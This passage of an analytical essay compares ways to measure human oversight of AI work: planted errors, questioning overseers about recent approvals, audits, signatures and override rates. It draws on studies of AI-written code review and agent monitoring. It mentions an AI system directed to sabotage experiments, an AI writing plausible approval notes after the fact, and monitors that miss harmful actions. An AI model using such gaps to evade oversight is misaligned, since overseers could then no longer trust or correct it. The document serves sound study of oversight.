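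The score also measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that the assessor thought to plant. Invented citations are easy to plant and have a clear right answer, but an assessor who plants nothing else will learn only whether reviewers look up citations. The needless concession in the tenant's defence is harder to use as a test, because two good lawyers might disagree about whether it was a mistake.

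### The understanding test with questions about recent approvals

A university can question a student weeks after an essay is due, but an overseer has to understand what they're approving when they approve it. An assessor could stop the overseer shortly after a decision, turn off the AI and ask what they approved, what would happen if it went wrong, and why they didn't reject it.

Peh and colleagues do something similar once a candidate has submitted their work. They mark an answer as right if it accurately describes what the work does, even if the work is wrong. This separates people who made a mistake from people who do not know what they submitted. A person can understand work that contains mistakes, or submit correct work without understanding it. The paper cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had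 passed every test.

Five questions about each of four decisions provide less evidence than 20 independent questions, because an overseer who misreads one decision will probably get several answers wrong. It is better to ask one or two questions about each of many decisions.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more thorough version for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would give the people responsible short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes. The people being questioned could use software to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them would have to show adequate understanding of each important aspect of the work. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone did.

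The auditors would look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, and the team would have to disclose anything it learned later. This is sensible, because someone could otherwise approve code without reading it and study it the night before the audit. It is also hard to enforce. Auditors can ask for notes made at the time of approval, but an AI system can write plausible ones afterward.

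The audits could work with small samples. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. But 17 audits without a failure show only that the true failure rate is probably below 16%, by the same reasoning Peh and colleagues use for the AI floor.

Questioning has a weakness that planted errors do not, because a well-informed bystander could explain a decision perfectly without having had any power to change it, just as Badea could explain Claude's proof. A good score shows that the overseer was able to exercise judgement about the decision, but not that they did or that anyone would have listened.

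Auditors may also disagree about what counts as adequate. Bodkin and colleagues want written standards for each grade, an appeal process, and allowances for anxiety, disability and people working in a second language. These measures should help, but nobody will know how closely two auditors agree until they have graded the same interviews separately.

### Why signatures and override rates mislead

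The accountability test does not produce a useful number. Everyone who signs has accepted responsibility, so a careful overseer and a careless one both score 100%. A signature is useful when something has gone wrong and somebody has to answer for it. Green's objection applies here too, since the person who signs often did not choose the system or decide how many cases an overseer must review in an hour.

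Accountability can still improve oversight. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. A company might reasonably require signatures for that reason, then use a separate measure to find out whether they improved oversight.

Override rates are numbers that most systems record automatically, but they don't show whether the overseer caught the AI's errors. The regulators' guidance that Green describes relies on them to some extent, treating constant agreement as a warning sign. The right override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are wrong. A perfect overseer overrides those 10, a rate of 1%. A careless one who rejects 1% of decisions at random has the same rate but will probably catch none of the errors.

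Setting a minimum rejection rate would make this worse. If the company required overseers to reject 5% of decisions, even the perfect overseer would have to overturn 40 correct ones. The judges in Green's survey readily overrode the software, and many of their overrides made the outcome worse.

Override rates become informative when the assessor knows which decisions were wrong and can separate good overrides from bad ones. To know this, the assessor needs planted errors or an independent check of a sample, which means using the verification test.

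### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an organisation can measure the wrong thing. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling developers' output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month to 44.3. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

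Human review became much thinner over the same period:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

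The study is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. Managers could also read its figures as proof that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, which may be partly true. But a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults, which would itself keep the reversal rate low. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

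The study also does not show that people stopped paying attention to AI code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval. An approval without a comment might come from a reviewer who read every line and found nothing wrong.

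The reversal rate describes the code the process produced and the comment rate describes what reviewers typed, so neither shows how many faults the reviewers would have caught. The company could have found out by planting the same kinds of fault in a sample of pull requests before and after the change, and removing them before the code went live. That would have shown which faults people caught, which the AI reviewers caught, and which both missed.

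### One document or thousands of actions

The opening section set five requirements for a measure of oversight. Override rates and the measures based on control and accountability each fail at least one of them badly.

| Measure | Can an assessor observe it? | Does it track influence or judgement? | Would two assessors agree? | Is it hard to fake? | Is it practical at volume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
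| Information share | Only with the full input and a model's probabilities | Poorly, because a veto hardly counts | Yes, with the same model and input | No | Yes, for text |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of error planted | Yes, if the errors are clear-cut | Fairly, if the AI floor is low | Yes, by sampling |
| Questions about approvals | Yes | It tracks understanding, not influence | Uncertain | Fairly, if prompt and unaided | Only by sampling |
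| Signature | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Override rate | Yes | Not without knowing which decisions were wrong | Yes | No | Yes |

For a single document, questioning is the better of the two promising measures. An assessor who asked the consultant about her report would soon discover that she could not explain its statistics. Planted errors work less well because one document can't hold enough of them. Twenty errors in 20 pages would be conspicuous. With only five, if a reviewer caught three, the 95% interval for their detection rate would be roughly 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use. An assessor can combine results from many documents, but the score then describes the reviewer's usual performance rather than their work on this report.

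That may be enough for a regulator. Under the GDPR, Uber needed to show that its reviewers' involvement was more than symbolic. If the company had regularly mixed in files of drivers whom the software had wrongly flagged, and its reviewers had cleared most of them, it would have had a much better argument and the kind of evidence that Green wants before an agency adopts an algorithm.

AI agents make the problem harder because they can produce more than anyone can read. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. "Led" means that the AI did most of the task while a human supervised, corrected and approved it. This definition does not require the human to understand the result. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

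A reviewer's score on the material they read can be very misleading when they read only a small share of the work. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and the reviewer reads a random 200, or 2%. A reviewer who catches 65% of the errors in that sample catches only about 1.3% of all the errors.

Most companies would use software to pick out suspicious actions instead. If the software flags 70% of harmful actions and the overseer stops 80% of the flagged ones, together they stop 56% of harmful actions. An assessor who tested the overseer only on flagged actions would report 80%. To measure the whole arrangement, the assessor must plant the harmful action among the agents' own work and see whether it reaches a person. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tests whether its oversight would catch an AI system that someone had directed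 to sabotage experiments. They object that it mostly tests automated monitoring rather than what people understand.

Questioning works better than reading for large volumes of work, because an assessor can ask about a whole project. Bodkin and colleagues would let one audit cover hundreds of agent runs if the runs served a single purpose. The people in charge would have to explain the design, the main decisions and the results, but not every line of code or model behavior that nobody in the field can explain. This is a reasonable standard for a research team, but it would not catch one harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones, so a company would also need to plant errors.

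Planting errors among working agents is risky. A fake instruction to delete a database is safe only if the database is a copy, and overseers may learn to recognise the copy. The assessor also has to time each response, because an overseer who spots a harmful deletion an hour after the agent has carried it out has found the error too late to prevent it.
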